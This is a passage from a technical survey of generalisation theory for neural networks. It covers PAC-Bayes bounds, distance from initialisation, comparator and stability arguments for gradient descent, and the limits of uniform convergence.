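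The guarantee covers the average error of the noisy network after the second optimisation, not the error of the network that SGD produced. To check how far the second optimisation had moved the weights, Dziugaite and Roy compared the SGD solution with 10,000 draws from the final posterior. For true labels, the SGD solution was closer to the posterior's centre than every draw, measured in standard deviations of the noise. This is a weak test because, with 471,000 weights, nearly all draws lie about 686 standard deviations from the centre. An SGD solution 600 standard deviations away would also have passed.

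Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, tested the method's components separately while keeping the posterior centred on the trained weights. On MNIST, moving the prior's centre from zero to $w_0$ made the bound non-vacuous, even with the same variance for every weight. Learning a separate variance for each weight barely improved the bound. This was partly due to poor optimisation, since variances computed from a formula improved the MNIST bounds by 5–10%. On CIFAR-10, all the bounds were vacuous.

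### Learning the prior from part of the data

The penalty can be much smaller if the prior is centred closer to the final weights. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, trained a network on a fraction $\alpha$ of the data and centred the prior on the resulting weights, $w_\alpha$. The bound remains valid if its training error uses only the other examples. With equal variances, its main term depends on

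$$\frac{\|w-w_\alpha\|^2}{2\sigma^2(1-\alpha)n}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ recovers the distance from initialisation. Using half the data for the prior reduces this term only if it cuts the squared distance by more than half.

In all three combinations of network and dataset they tested, the best bound had $\alpha$ above zero. Their best bound on MNIST was about 11%, compared with 46% in earlier work. Here they centred the posterior on the weights that SGD found and did not optimise the centre further. The bound was looser when they trained to a lower training error, which suggests that the weights move late in training in ways that can't be predicted from the first part of the data. When they instead optimised the bound directly for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the noisy network had an error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%, compared with an error of about 16% from standard training.

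It is less clear that such bounds explain generalisation. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, observe that these bounds are usually close to what one would get by training only on the data used to learn the prior and testing on the rest. A small $\sigma$ also forces the posterior to stay almost equal to the prior, so very little learning happens between them. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) likewise objects that a bound hardly better than a direct test of the prior shows only that the prior was already accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues agree that a held-out test explains nothing by itself, but they defend learned priors on the grounds that these show that most of the variation in SGD's final weights arises early in training.

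Picard-Weibel and colleagues also proved that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best guarantee any posterior can achieve depends only on how training error is distributed among networks drawn from the prior, and not on the geometry of weight space. This holds for priors centred on $w_0$. The term $r^2/2\sigma^2$ is the KL divergence between one convenient posterior and such a prior, and a different posterior might achieve a better bound with the same prior.

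Priors centred on the initialisation are still in use. *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) trains an algorithm's parameters in stages and uses a Gaussian random walk starting at the initial parameters as its prior. At each stage, the posterior adds the trained change to the same noise, so the penalty is the sum of the squared changes divided by twice the noise variance.

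### Returning to the network without noise

One can bound the error of the trained network itself by showing that the noise hardly changes its outputs. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues do this in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) for every network in a ball of radius $R$ around a fixed start. They apply the result to texture classification, where the network starts as an exact implementation of a known algorithm for computing image statistics. The theorem covers any start chosen without using the training data, including a random one.

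The proof begins with a margin $\gamma$. Suppose that, with probability at least ½, the noise changes every output by less than $\gamma/4$ on every possible input. A margin is a difference between two outputs, so it changes by less than $\gamma/2$. Going from the trained network to the noisy one costs $\gamma/2$ of margin, and going back on the training data costs another $\gamma/2$. The trained network's error is therefore at most the share of training examples with a margin of $\gamma$ or less, plus

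$$4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}$$

The next step is to find how much noise satisfies this condition. Assume that, for every network in the ball, the outputs change by less than $\gamma/4$ whenever the perturbation of each weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most $\tau$. Gaussian noise on a matrix with up to $h$ rows and columns has a spectral norm that grows as $\sigma\sqrt h$. To keep the noise on all $L$ matrices below $\tau$ with probability at least ½, the proof sets

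$$\sigma = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2h\ln(4Lh)}}$$

Substituting this into $R^2/2\sigma^2$ gives a penalty of

$$\frac{R^2\,h\ln(4Lh)}{\tau^2}$$

The factor $h$ is the width of the widest layer. It enters $r^2/2\sigma^2$ through $\sigma$, because a wider matrix needs less noise per weight to keep the same spectral norm. The example in the table uses three square matrices, $R = 5$, 55,000 examples and $\tau = 0.1$, which is a twentieth of the spectral norm of a typical initial matrix.

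| | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise per weight, $\sigma$ | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |
| KL penalty | 24 million | 111 million |
| Bound on the gap | 84 | 179 |

For fixed $R$ and $\tau$, quadrupling the network's width slightly more than doubles the bound. Nagarajan and Kolter made a similar point about an earlier analysis of this type. Using distance from initialisation instead of distance from zero improves it by a factor of $\sqrt m$, but some dependence on width remains.

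Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues stress that their bound is proportional to $R/\sqrt n$, but this holds only if $\tau$ is fixed. Their stability result for the texture network makes $\tau$ shrink as the ball grows. With three layers and a small $\gamma$, $\tau$ is roughly proportional to $1/(1+R)^2$. Increasing $R$ from 1 to 3 then makes the main term of the bound about 12 times larger, instead of the three times larger it would be with $\tau$ fixed.

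They present the bound as a reason to limit the distance during training, not as a numerical guarantee. In their experiments on four image datasets, networks that stayed closer to the texture algorithm tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. The same architecture with random starting weights had a larger gap than this trend would predict from its distance, so distance alone didn't account for the difference.

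Other proofs use less pessimistic conditions on the noise. *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (2019) uses the network's resistance to weight noise, as measured on the training data, and avoids a product of spectral norms that grows exponentially with depth. However, a result showing that uniform convergence can fail also applies to bounds for networks without noise.

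*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) adds a term for the difference between the average loss of the noisy networks and the loss at their centre. For small noise, this difference is about $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the weight axes. The term can therefore be small even for a network with many weights if the loss curves sharply in only a few directions.

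## How does squared distance set training time and test error?

Squared distance from initialisation also appears in analyses that add no noise to the weights. These analyses measure the progress of gradient descent against a comparator, which is any fixed set of weights $v$ with low loss. Let $\Delta = \|v-w_0\|$ be the comparator's distance from the starting weights $w_0$. Then $\Delta^2$ determines how many steps the analyses require to reach a given training loss, and it appears in their bounds on test error.

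### Progress towards a comparator

Suppose the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is convex, so that its graph never dips below any of its tangent planes, and that its gradient changes by at most $H$ times the distance moved. After a gradient step of size $\eta$, the squared distance to the comparator is

$$\|w_{k+1}-v\|^2 = \|w_k-v\|^2 - 2\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(w_k)\cdot(w_k-v) + \eta^2\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(w_k)\|^2$$

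Convexity makes the inner product at least $\mathcal{L}(w_k)-\mathcal{L}(v)$. If $\eta \le 1/H$, the last term is at most $2\eta\,[\mathcal{L}(w_k)-\mathcal{L}(w_{k+1})]$, as in the derivation of the time-dependent distance bound. Together these give

$$\|w_{k+1}-v\|^2 \le \|w_k-v\|^2 - 2\eta\,\big[\mathcal{L}(w_{k+1})-\mathcal{L}(v)\big]$$

As long as the loss stays above the comparator's, every step brings the weights closer to $v$. The squared distance starts at $\Delta^2$ and can't fall below zero, so summing over $T$ steps gives

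$$\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}(w_k) \le \mathcal{L}(v) + \frac{\Delta^2}{2\eta T}$$

The loss falls at every step, so the right side also bounds the final loss. With $\Delta = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the extra term is 0.5 after 1,000 steps and 0.05 after 10,000. If the comparator is twice as far away, the same guarantee takes four times as many steps.

$\Delta$ is the distance from initialisation to some good solution $v$, which need not be known or be the one that training finds. The inequality holds for every $v$, so the tightest bound comes from the $v$ that minimises the loss plus $\|v-w_0\|^2/(2\eta T)$. The second term penalises squared distance from initialisation, and it weakens as $T$ grows. The best $v$ is therefore close to initialisation with a moderate loss early in training, but can be farther away and fit better later.

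If $v$ fits the data exactly, the weights never get farther from $v than their starting distance $\Delta$, so they end at a distance $r$ of at most $2\Delta$ from initialisation. In a linear model with squared loss, gradient descent converges to the exact fit nearest the initialisation, so $r$ approaches the smallest possible $\Delta$. With logistic loss on separable data, $r$ grows without limit, but for any target loss above zero, a fixed comparator at a finite distance is enough.

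The labels affect training time through $\Delta^2$. In the linear approximation of a wide two-layer ReLU network, an exact fit to random $\pm1$ labels has an average squared distance of at least $2n$. For labels equal to $\beta\cdot x$ with $\|\beta\| = 1$, the squared distance is at most 9. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, the loss is half the mean squared error, and $\eta = 1$. With an exact fit as the comparator, the inequality guarantees a loss of at most 0.05 after 90 steps for the linear rule, but only after about 200,000 steps or more for random labels. If the inputs are all at right angles to each other, gradient descent takes about 23,000 steps on random labels, so the bound is loose, but random labels do take much longer to fit than the linear rule.

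### Why wide networks are almost convex

A network's loss is not convex in the weights, because the outputs are not linear in them. But squared loss is convex in the output, so on a single example with label $y$

$$\ell(v) \ge \ell(w) + (f_w-y)(f_v-f_w)$$

If $f_v-f_w$ were exactly $\nabla f_w\cdot(v-w)$, the loss would satisfy the ordinary convexity inequality between $w$ and $v$. It can therefore violate that inequality by at most $|f_w-y|$ times the error of the linear approximation.

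That error is easy to bound for a two-layer network with a factor of $1/\sqrt m$, output weights of $\pm1$ and a smooth activation function $\phi$. Moving one unit's weights doesn't change another unit's gradient, so the matrix of second derivatives splits into $m$ separate blocks. Its spectral norm is that of the largest block, and every block contains the factor $1/\sqrt m$. If $|\phi''| \le B$ and the inputs have length 1, then

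$$\big|f_v-f_w-\nabla f_w\cdot(v-w)\big| \le \frac{B}{2\sqrt m}\,\|v-w\|^2$$

The loss may still curve downwards, but only by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$. This property is called weak convexity.

To extend the comparator argument to the network, suppose its output starts at zero, the labels lie between −1 and 1, and the loss falls at every step. The mean absolute error is then at most 1, and each step adds at most $\eta B\|w_k-v\|^2/\sqrt m$ to the squared distance from $v$. Over $T$ steps, these additions increase the squared distance by a factor of at most $e^{\eta TB/\sqrt m}$. If $\sqrt m \ge B\eta T$, this factor is at most $e$, and the average loss is at most $2\Delta^2/(\eta T)$ for a comparator that fits the labels exactly, which is four times the convex bound. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, the condition requires at least 10,000 units for 1,000 steps and a million units for 10,000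 steps.

ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so Zhou and colleagues instead count how many units switch on or off. Suppose a layer of width $m$ in a deep ReLU network moves by at most $R$. For any threshold $t$, about $mt$ units start with an input within $t$ of zero, and any of these might switch. Any other unit that switches must have its input change by more than $t$. For a fixed depth, the squared input changes sum to order $R^2$, so at most about $R^2/t^2$ units can switch this way. Choosing $t$ to make the two counts equal gives about $(mR)^{2/3}$ switches. The gradient changes by about the square root of the fraction of units that switched, which is of order $R^{1/3}m^{-1/6}$. For a fixed $R$, halving this change takes 64 times the width, compared with four times the width for a smooth activation.

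### From stability to test error

The comparator inequality bounds only the training loss. Algorithmic stability provides one way to extend it to new data. Replace training example $z_i$ with a fresh one and train again from the same start, reaching weights $w^{(i)}$. The second run never used $z_i$, so its loss on $z_i$ is a fair measure of test loss. Averaged over random training sets,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}\big] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w^{(i)};z_i)-\ell(w;z_i)\big]$$

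If swapping one example barely changes the result of training, the gap is small.

The final distance between the two runs depends on $\Delta$. Suppose the loss on each example is non-negative, convex and smooth with constant $H$, the step size is at most $1/(2H)$, and $v$ has zero loss on every possible example.

1. A gradient step on the $n-1$ shared examples can't move the two runs farther apart, because the loss is convex and the step is small.
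2. The swapped example pushes them apart by at most $\eta/n$ times the sum of its gradient lengths in the two runs. By smoothness, each squared gradient length is at most $2H$ times the loss on that example, so the push weakens as the fit improves.
3. The comparator argument limits the sum of the training losses over all steps to $\Delta^2/\eta$. The mean squared separation after $T$ steps is then at most $8H\eta T\Delta^2/n^2$.
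4. Multiplying the separation by the final gradient, and allowing for curvature, limits the expected gap to $\frac{4H\Delta^2}{n}\big(1+\frac{H\eta T}{n}\big)$.

The training loss is at most $\Delta^2/(\eta T)$. Stopping at $\eta T = n/(2H)$ therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss}] \le \frac{8H\Delta^2}{n}$$

In the earlier example with the linear rule, $\Delta^2$ is 9 and $H$ is about ½, so the bound is 0.0036 for 10,000 examples. Random labels have no comparator that fits every possible example, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

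Noise in the labels also changes the best stopping time. If even the comparator has a positive loss, the swapped example keeps pushing the runs apart, and the gap grows in proportion to $\eta T/n$. For a fixed noise level and $H$, the test loss exceeds the comparator's by order

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta T}{n}$$

This is smallest when $\eta T$ is proportional to $\Delta\sqrt n$, which gives an excess of order $\Delta/\sqrt n$. Training longer lowers the first term but raises the second.

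In a wide network, the loss is only weakly convex, so a gradient step can push the two runs slightly apart. The effect stays small if $\sqrt m$ is large compared with $\eta T$, though a full proof also has to control the errors along both runs. *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (Richards and Kuzborskij, 2021) gives such an analysis for smooth activation functions, and *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei, Jin and Ying, 2022) extends it to SGD. For regression, both give an excess of order $1/\sqrt n$, according to *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

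Taheri and Thrampoulidis reduced the width needed for classification by using a stronger property, which Lei and Xie call self-bound weak convexity. The slope of the logistic loss with respect to the output never exceeds the loss. Any downward curvature is therefore at most of order $1/\sqrt m$ times the current loss, so it shrinks as training reduces the loss. The width then only needs to be polylogarithmic, growing as a power of a logarithm. A 2025 paper by Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar extended stability bounds to deep classifiers with smooth activations.

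### A comparator built from a margin

Ji and Telgarsky had already proved results for two-layer ReLU networks of polylogarithmic width by constructing a comparator close to initialisation. They assume that each hidden unit can be assigned a direction vector, which has length at most 1 and depends only on the unit's initial weights, so that moving all the units along their vectors improves the score on every training example. In the infinite-width limit, the score must rise by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance moved.

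The comparator moves each unit by at most $\lambda/\sqrt m$, so $\Delta$ is at most $\lambda$ and every score rises by about $\lambda\gamma$. Logistic loss falls exponentially as the score rises, which is why a short distance is enough. For an average training loss of $\epsilon$, with a permitted failure probability of $3\delta$, the proof uses

$$\lambda = \frac4\gamma\left(\sqrt{2\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}+\ln\frac4\epsilon\right)$$

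The square-root term in $\lambda$ accounts for the random starting outputs, and the other logarithm brings the comparator's loss down to $\epsilon/4$. In Ji and Telgarsky's version of the inequality, the average training loss is at most $\lambda^2/(\eta T)$ plus twice the comparator's loss. With $T = 2\lambda^2/(\eta\epsilon)$, each of these two terms is at most $\epsilon/2$.

Their proof has no curvature term. Doubling the weights of a ReLU layer doubles its output, so $f_w = \nabla f_w\cdot w$ holds exactly. This lets them evaluate the comparator in the linear approximation at the current weights, where the logistic loss is convex. They still have to show that the comparator keeps its margin as units switch on and off, which requires each unit's weights to stay close to their starting values.

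Earlier proofs bounded this movement by a quantity that grows as $\sqrt T$, which made the required width a power of $1/\epsilon$. Ji and Telgarsky found a bound that grows only with $\lambda$. Each step moves the weights in the comparator's direction by an amount proportional to the average slope of the loss, but the total distance available in that direction is limited. Each unit therefore moves at most $4\lambda/(\gamma\sqrt m)$, and a width of $4096\lambda^2/\gamma^6$ is sufficient. For $\epsilon = \delta = 0.01$, this formula gives:

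| Sufficient width | $n$ = 10,000 | $n$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ = 0.5 | 2.2 billion | 2.5 billion |
| $\gamma$ = 0.1 | 870 trillion | 990 trillion |

A hundredfold increase in $n$ raises the width by only 14%, whereas a width requirement of order $n^6$ would rise by a factor of a trillion. But the widths are still enormous. About half the units are inactive on any input, so the margin can't exceed ½ and the first row is the best case.

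The margin also depends on the labels. For random labels, it is at most $1/\sqrt{20n}$ with probability 0.9, and the sufficient width then grows at least as $n^4$. Ji and Telgarsky contrast this with a dataset of $2^d$ possible inputs whose labels depend on only two coordinates. Its margin is at least $1/(60d)$, so even if the training set contains every input, $1/\gamma$ grows only as $\log n$. On the same data, they proved that the starting gradients of a network with at most $\sqrt{d-2}/4$ units have an even chance of being unable to separate some set of four points. Proofs that rely on the starting gradients therefore require width to grow at least somewhat with $1/\gamma$.

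For full gradient descent, combining the small movement from initialisation with a Rademacher bound gives a bound on test error whose main term is of order $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt n)$. With the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, this term stays above 1 until $n$ reaches about 610,000, even for $\gamma = 0.5$.

SGD that uses each example once has a better rate. Each example is new when SGD reaches it, so its loss just before the update is an unbiased estimate of the test loss. The comparator inequality with $T = n$ then directly bounds the average test error over the run, at order $\lambda^2/n$, or $1/(\gamma^2n)$ up to logarithms.

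### Optimal rates for deep networks

Two 2026 papers prove the best possible rates for deep networks trained on regression problems, one for ReLU and one for smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent. Both measure the excess loss over the best predictor, which outputs the average label for each input. Both assume inputs of length 1 and labels between −1 and 1, and make two assumptions about the infinite-width tangent kernel. Let $\lambda_i$ be the kernel's eigenvalues over the whole input distribution, and $f_i$ the size of the best predictor's component along the $i$th eigenfunction.

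- The best predictor has smoothness $b > 0$, meaning that $\sum_i f_i^2/\lambda_i^{2b}$ is finite.
- The kernel has a capacity exponent $c$ between 0 and 1. Roughly, $\lambda_i$ falls at least as fast as $i^{-1/c}$. The case $c = 1$ always holds.

When $b = \tfrac12$, the sum is the squared distance that the weights of the infinite-width linear model must move to represent the best predictor. So $b \ge \tfrac12$ guarantees a comparator at a finite distance. For smaller $b$, there may be only approximate comparators, and the more accurate ones are farther from initialisation.

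If $2b+c > 1$ and the network is wide enough, both gradient descent and SGD reach an excess loss of order

$$n^{-2b/(2b+c)}$$

up to logarithmic factors. For $b = \tfrac12$ and $c = 1$, this is the $1/\sqrt n$ of the stability bounds. For $b = 1$ and $c = \tfrac12$, it is $n^{-4/5}$.

The rate is minimax-optimal, meaning no learning method can guarantee a faster one for every problem that satisfies the same two conditions. Kernel methods already achieve this rate, so the theorems show that sufficiently wide networks match kernel methods on these problems. They do not show whether networks do better on problems with more structure.

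Both proofs compare the network with gradient descent on the infinite-width kernel, and use the bound $\|w_k-w_0\|^2 \le 4\eta k$ to show that the weights stay in a ball of radius $R = 2\sqrt{\eta T}$ around $w_0$. With smooth activations, the second derivatives in this ball are at most of order $R/\sqrt m$, ignoring logarithms and depth. The network's output therefore differs from its linear approximation by at most order $R^3/\sqrt m$, and the squared difference is at most of order $(\eta T)^3/m$. The distance bound thus determines how wide the network has to be, but the rate comes from $b$ and $c$.

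Gradient descent needs a training time $\eta T$ of order $n^{1/(2b+c)}$. For $b = \tfrac12$ and $c = 1$, that is about $\sqrt n$ steps on the full dataset, or $n^{3/2}$ gradient computations. SGD reaches the same rate with about $n$ single-example steps, but needs a smaller step size and a wider network. The table gives the conditions for gradient descent for these values of $b$ and $c$, with a failure probability of 1%.

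| | ReLU | Smooth activations |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference from kernel method | $(\eta T)^4/m^{1/3}$ | $(\eta T)^4/m$ |
| Growth of width with $n$ | $n^{7.5}$ | $n^{2.5}$ |
| Growth of width with depth | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Fewest examples allowed | 690 billion | 2 billion |

The last row comes from explicit conditions in the theorems, which were not optimised. For a smoother target with $b = 1$, the minimum number of examples falls to 2 billion for ReLU and 24 million for smooth activations.

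Much smaller networks can behave similarly on simple problems. In the smooth-activation paper, Zhou and colleagues trained networks with 64 to 512 units per layer to predict a quadratic function of five variables. After a short initial period, the squared distance from initialisation grew roughly in proportion to training time and was smaller in wider networks. The wider networks' test errors were also closer to the kernel method's.

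These settings are still very different from the networks people use. Both papers study fully connected networks with fixed output weights, trained without momentum or adaptive step sizes. Both also initialise the last hidden layer in cancelling pairs, as in coupled initialisation, so the network's output and the gradients of all earlier layers start at zero. In the limiting kernel, only the last hidden layer learns, and the layers below it supply fixed random features. Zhou and colleagues say that proving guarantees for networks that learn their features is an open problem.

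## What goes wrong as the training set grows?

Most of the bounds on test error so far contain either $r/\sqrt n$ or $r^2/n$, so they improve with more data only if the distance from initialisation grows slowly enough. In their first paper on this distance, Nagarajan and Kolter found that it typically grows at a rate between $n^{0.25}$ and $n^{0.4}$ when the labels are clean. It grew faster in narrow networks and with noisy labels.

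In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) examined how this growth affects the bounds. They trained ReLU networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on different numbers of MNIST images, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step. They stopped each run once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10.

The distance grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, while test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$. The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a related PAC-Bayes bound by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues both grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. The table shows what these rates imply for a training set 256 times larger.

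| Quantity | Rate | Change with 256 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | $n^{-0.43}$ | 11 times smaller |
| $r/\sqrt n$, if $r$ grows as $n^{0.4}$ | $n^{-0.1}$ | 1.7 times smaller |
| $r^2/n$, if $r$ grows as $n^{0.4}$ | $n^{-0.2}$ | 3 times smaller |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | $n$ | 256 times larger |
| The two published bounds | $n^{0.68}$ | 43 times larger |

So even an ideal bound proportional to $r/\sqrt n$, with no dependence on width or depth, would shrink far more slowly than the test error. The old parameter-counting bound does better in this one respect because it falls as $1/\sqrt n$, a 16-fold decrease.

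The two published bounds get worse because they also contain the product of the spectral norms. They divide each layer's distance by that layer's spectral norm, which offsets only part of the growth. If all five spectral norms grew equally, each norm and each relative distance would grow as $n^{0.2}$. Multiplying the relative distance by the product of the norms, which grows as $n$, and dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives $n^{0.2+1-0.5} = n^{0.7}$, close to the measured rate. This is only a rough check, because the first layer's norm and distance grew fastest.

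Using a larger margin in the bounds doesn't fix this. The median margin on the training images grew only as $n^{0.2}$, so substituting it for the margin of 10 still leaves the bounds growing as $n^{0.48}$. The substitution also adds ½ to the guaranteed error rate, because half the training images fall below the median.

Measuring distance from a different point chosen before training, instead of from $W_0$, would not avoid the growth with $n$. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks from the same initialisation on two separate samples, and the distance between the two trained networks also grew with $n$, much as $r$ did. Any ball that contains both networks must have a radius of at least half that distance. Even two runs on the same sample, with the examples in a different order, ended farther apart as $n$ grew. Yet the networks on the straight line between the solutions from two separate samples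 all had the same test error as the solutions themselves, so evidently much of the movement has little effect on accuracy.

The results depend on the training settings. With batches of 32, the bounds fell as $n^{-0.23}$, still more slowly than the test error, which fell as $n^{-0.44}$. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the improvement to larger batches putting less noise into the updates. With one hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds were almost constant, falling at best as $n^{-0.066}$, while test error fell as $n^{-0.35}$. In the deeper networks trained on one example per step, the bounds also grew at widths of 128 and 2,000.

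### Why more data means more movement

Nagarajan and Kolter point out that Belkin, Ma and Mandal had already seen norms grow with $n$ in kernel methods and attributed the growth to noisy labels. The MNIST networks, however, had clean labels. A linear model trained with squared loss shows why the distance grows even without noisy labels.

Gradient descent on such a model ends at the exact fit nearest to $w_0$. Adding an example rules out some exact fits and creates no new ones, so the nearest one can't get closer. Let $w_{k-1}$ be the nearest fit to the first $k-1$ examples, and let $\rho_k$ be its error on example $k$. Let $u_k$ be the part of that example's input at right angles to all the earlier inputs. Fitting the new example without disturbing the old ones requires a move of length $|\rho_k|/\|u_k\|$ along $u_k$. These moves are at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras

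$$r^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\rho_k^2}{\|u_k\|^2}$$

The fit $w_{k-1}$ does not use example $k$, so $\rho_k^2$ is an unbiased estimate of the test error after training on $k-1$ examples. The squared distance is therefore a weighted sum of test-error estimates at all smaller sample sizes.

Suppose the test error falls as $k^{-a}$, with $a$ below 1, and $\|u_k\|$ stays about constant. Then $r^2$ grows as $n^{1-a}$, so $r^2/n$ falls as $n^{-a}$, as fast as the test error. But $r/\sqrt n$ falls only as $n^{-a/2}$, like the square root of the test error. A bound proportional to $r/\sqrt n$ will therefore fall more slowly than the test error, even for a linear model on easy data.

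Nagarajan and Kolter also trained networks with squared loss, stopping at an average loss of 0.05. The test loss fell as $n^{-0.38}$. From that rate, this calculation predicts that the distance grows as $n^{0.31}$, and the measured growth was about $n^{0.35}$. Slightly faster growth makes sense because later inputs overlap more with earlier ones, which makes $\|u_k\|$ smaller. But the networks were not linear and training stopped short of an exact fit, so the close match may be partly luck.

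### A linear classifier with good test error and a useless bound

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the underlying problem is uniform convergence, the requirement that training and test error be close for every function in a class at once. Their simplest example is a linear classifier with two equally likely labels, $y = \pm1$. Each input has two parts:

- The signal $x_1 = 2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$ in a small number of dimensions.
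- The noise $x_2$, with $D$ independent normal entries of variance $32/D$. Its squared length is about 32.

The weights start at zero. Training takes one gradient step of size 1 per example to increase $y\,w\cdot x$, the score for the correct label. The weights on the two parts become

$$w_1 = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i}$$

The signal contributes $2nu\cdot2u = 4$ to the score of every input. On a training example, the noise contributes about 32 more, because that example's own noise vector is one of the terms in $w_2$. On a new example, the noise is nearly at right angles to $w_2$ and contributes zero on average. The standard deviation of its contribution is $32\sqrt{n/D}$, which is about 1 with 1,000 examples and a million noise dimensions.

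| Input | Signal | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | About 32 | About 36 |
| New example | 4 | About 0, give or take 1 | About 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | About −32 | About −28 |

The classifier gets about 0.004% of new examples wrong. Its distance from initialisation is $\sqrt{4n+32n} = 6\sqrt n$, and the noise weights $w_2$ account for eight-ninths of the squared distance. The usual Rademacher bound for linear classifiers, $2r\|x\|/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ with a margin $\gamma$ of 36, is about 1.9 for every $n$. If we set $w_2$ to zero, the same formula gives $2/\sqrt n$, or 0.06 for 1,000 examples. So the noise weights make the bound vacuous while barely affecting predictions on new data.

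### Why a smaller class doesn't help

Nagarajan and Kolter use the last row of the table to show that no property other than distance would pick out a smaller class with a better bound. They construct a set $S'$ from the training set $S$ by reversing the noise part of every input and keeping the signal and the label. The classifier trained on $S$ gets every example in $S'$ wrong. Yet $S'$ is just as likely a sample as $S$, because reversing Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution.

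A uniform bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ may ignore a set of samples with total probability $\delta$. To make the bound as tight as possible, let the class contain only the classifiers that training returns on the remaining samples. Now draw $S$ at random and consider four events:

1. $S$ is one of the remaining samples. This fails with probability at most $\delta$.
2. $S'$ is one of the remaining samples. This also fails with probability at most $\delta$, because $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$.
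3. The classifier trained on $S$ has a test error of at most $\varepsilon$. This fails with probability at most $\delta$.
4. The same classifier gets all of $S'$ wrong. This fails with probability at most $2\delta/3$.

The failure probabilities add up to less than $4\delta$, so if $\delta$ is at most ¼, all four events happen for some $S$. The classifier trained on this $S$ is in the class, and it has an error of 1 on the permitted sample $S'$ and a test error of at most $\varepsilon$. Any bound on the absolute difference between training and test error must therefore be at least $1-\varepsilon$. The theorem requires $D$ to be at least of order $n\ln(n/\delta)$ and $n\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

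Each classifier has its own altered sample. Ignoring one of these samples would make almost no difference, but the ignored set has to be the same for all classifiers, and it can't include all their altered samples. The argument also applies to bounds whose value differs between classifiers, such as those that use each classifier's measured distance from initialisation.

This argument does not cover one-sided bounds, which only limit how far test error can exceed training error. The classifier's error on $S'$ is higher than its test error, which does not violate such a bound. A one-sided bound of $\varepsilon$ holds because every classifier in the class has low test error, but this helps only someone who already knows that the test error is low. Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing proof techniques bound the difference in both directions, and they show that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same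 problem.

The example is artificial because the signal gets weaker and the number of noise dimensions increases as $n$ grows, and because training takes a single step per example. In a second example, which uses ordinary training, a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units learned to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as about $n^{-0.5}$ between 4,096 and 65,536 examples. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network got all of these points wrong, although they too have the same distribution as the training set. With radii of 1 and 2, however, it got them all right, so the argument fails there. They conjecture that SGD generally finds a decision boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training points.

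### Applying uniform convergence to a surrogate

The replies to this result accept the theorem and change how uniform convergence enters the proof. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply it to a surrogate $q$, a predictor similar to the trained one, $h$, but less closely tied to the training data. Write $L$ for test error and $\hat L$ for training error. The expected gap splits into three parts:

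$$\mathbb{E}[L(h)-\hat L(h)] = \mathbb{E}[L(h)-L(q)] + \mathbb{E}[L(q)-\hat L(q)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat L(q)-\hat L(h)]$$

Uniform convergence has to bound only the middle part. The other two parts measure how much the surrogate differs from the trained predictor, one on new data and the other on the training data.

They test the idea on an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. The inputs are strings of bits, and the classifier is wrong only on the training inputs with every bit flipped. With 10,000 training examples and 100 bits, its test error is practically zero, but a two-sided uniform bound over such classifiers is close to 1. The surrogate averages the classifiers obtained by redrawing the first $k$ bits of each training input at random. Their bound on the original classifier's generalisation gap is then 0.14 for $k = 20$ and 0.0001 for $k = 30$. Uniform convergence works here once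 a modest amount of information about the training set is removed.

In linear regression with noisy labels, the surrogate is the smallest-norm exact fit to the labels without the noise. Uniform convergence holds for this surrogate under conditions that Bartlett, Long and colleagues introduced to prove that fitting noisy labels exactly can be harmless. But as $n$ grows, the surrogate's training error on the noisy labels approaches the variance of the label noise rather than zero, and a separate argument has to show that fitting this noise adds little error on new data.

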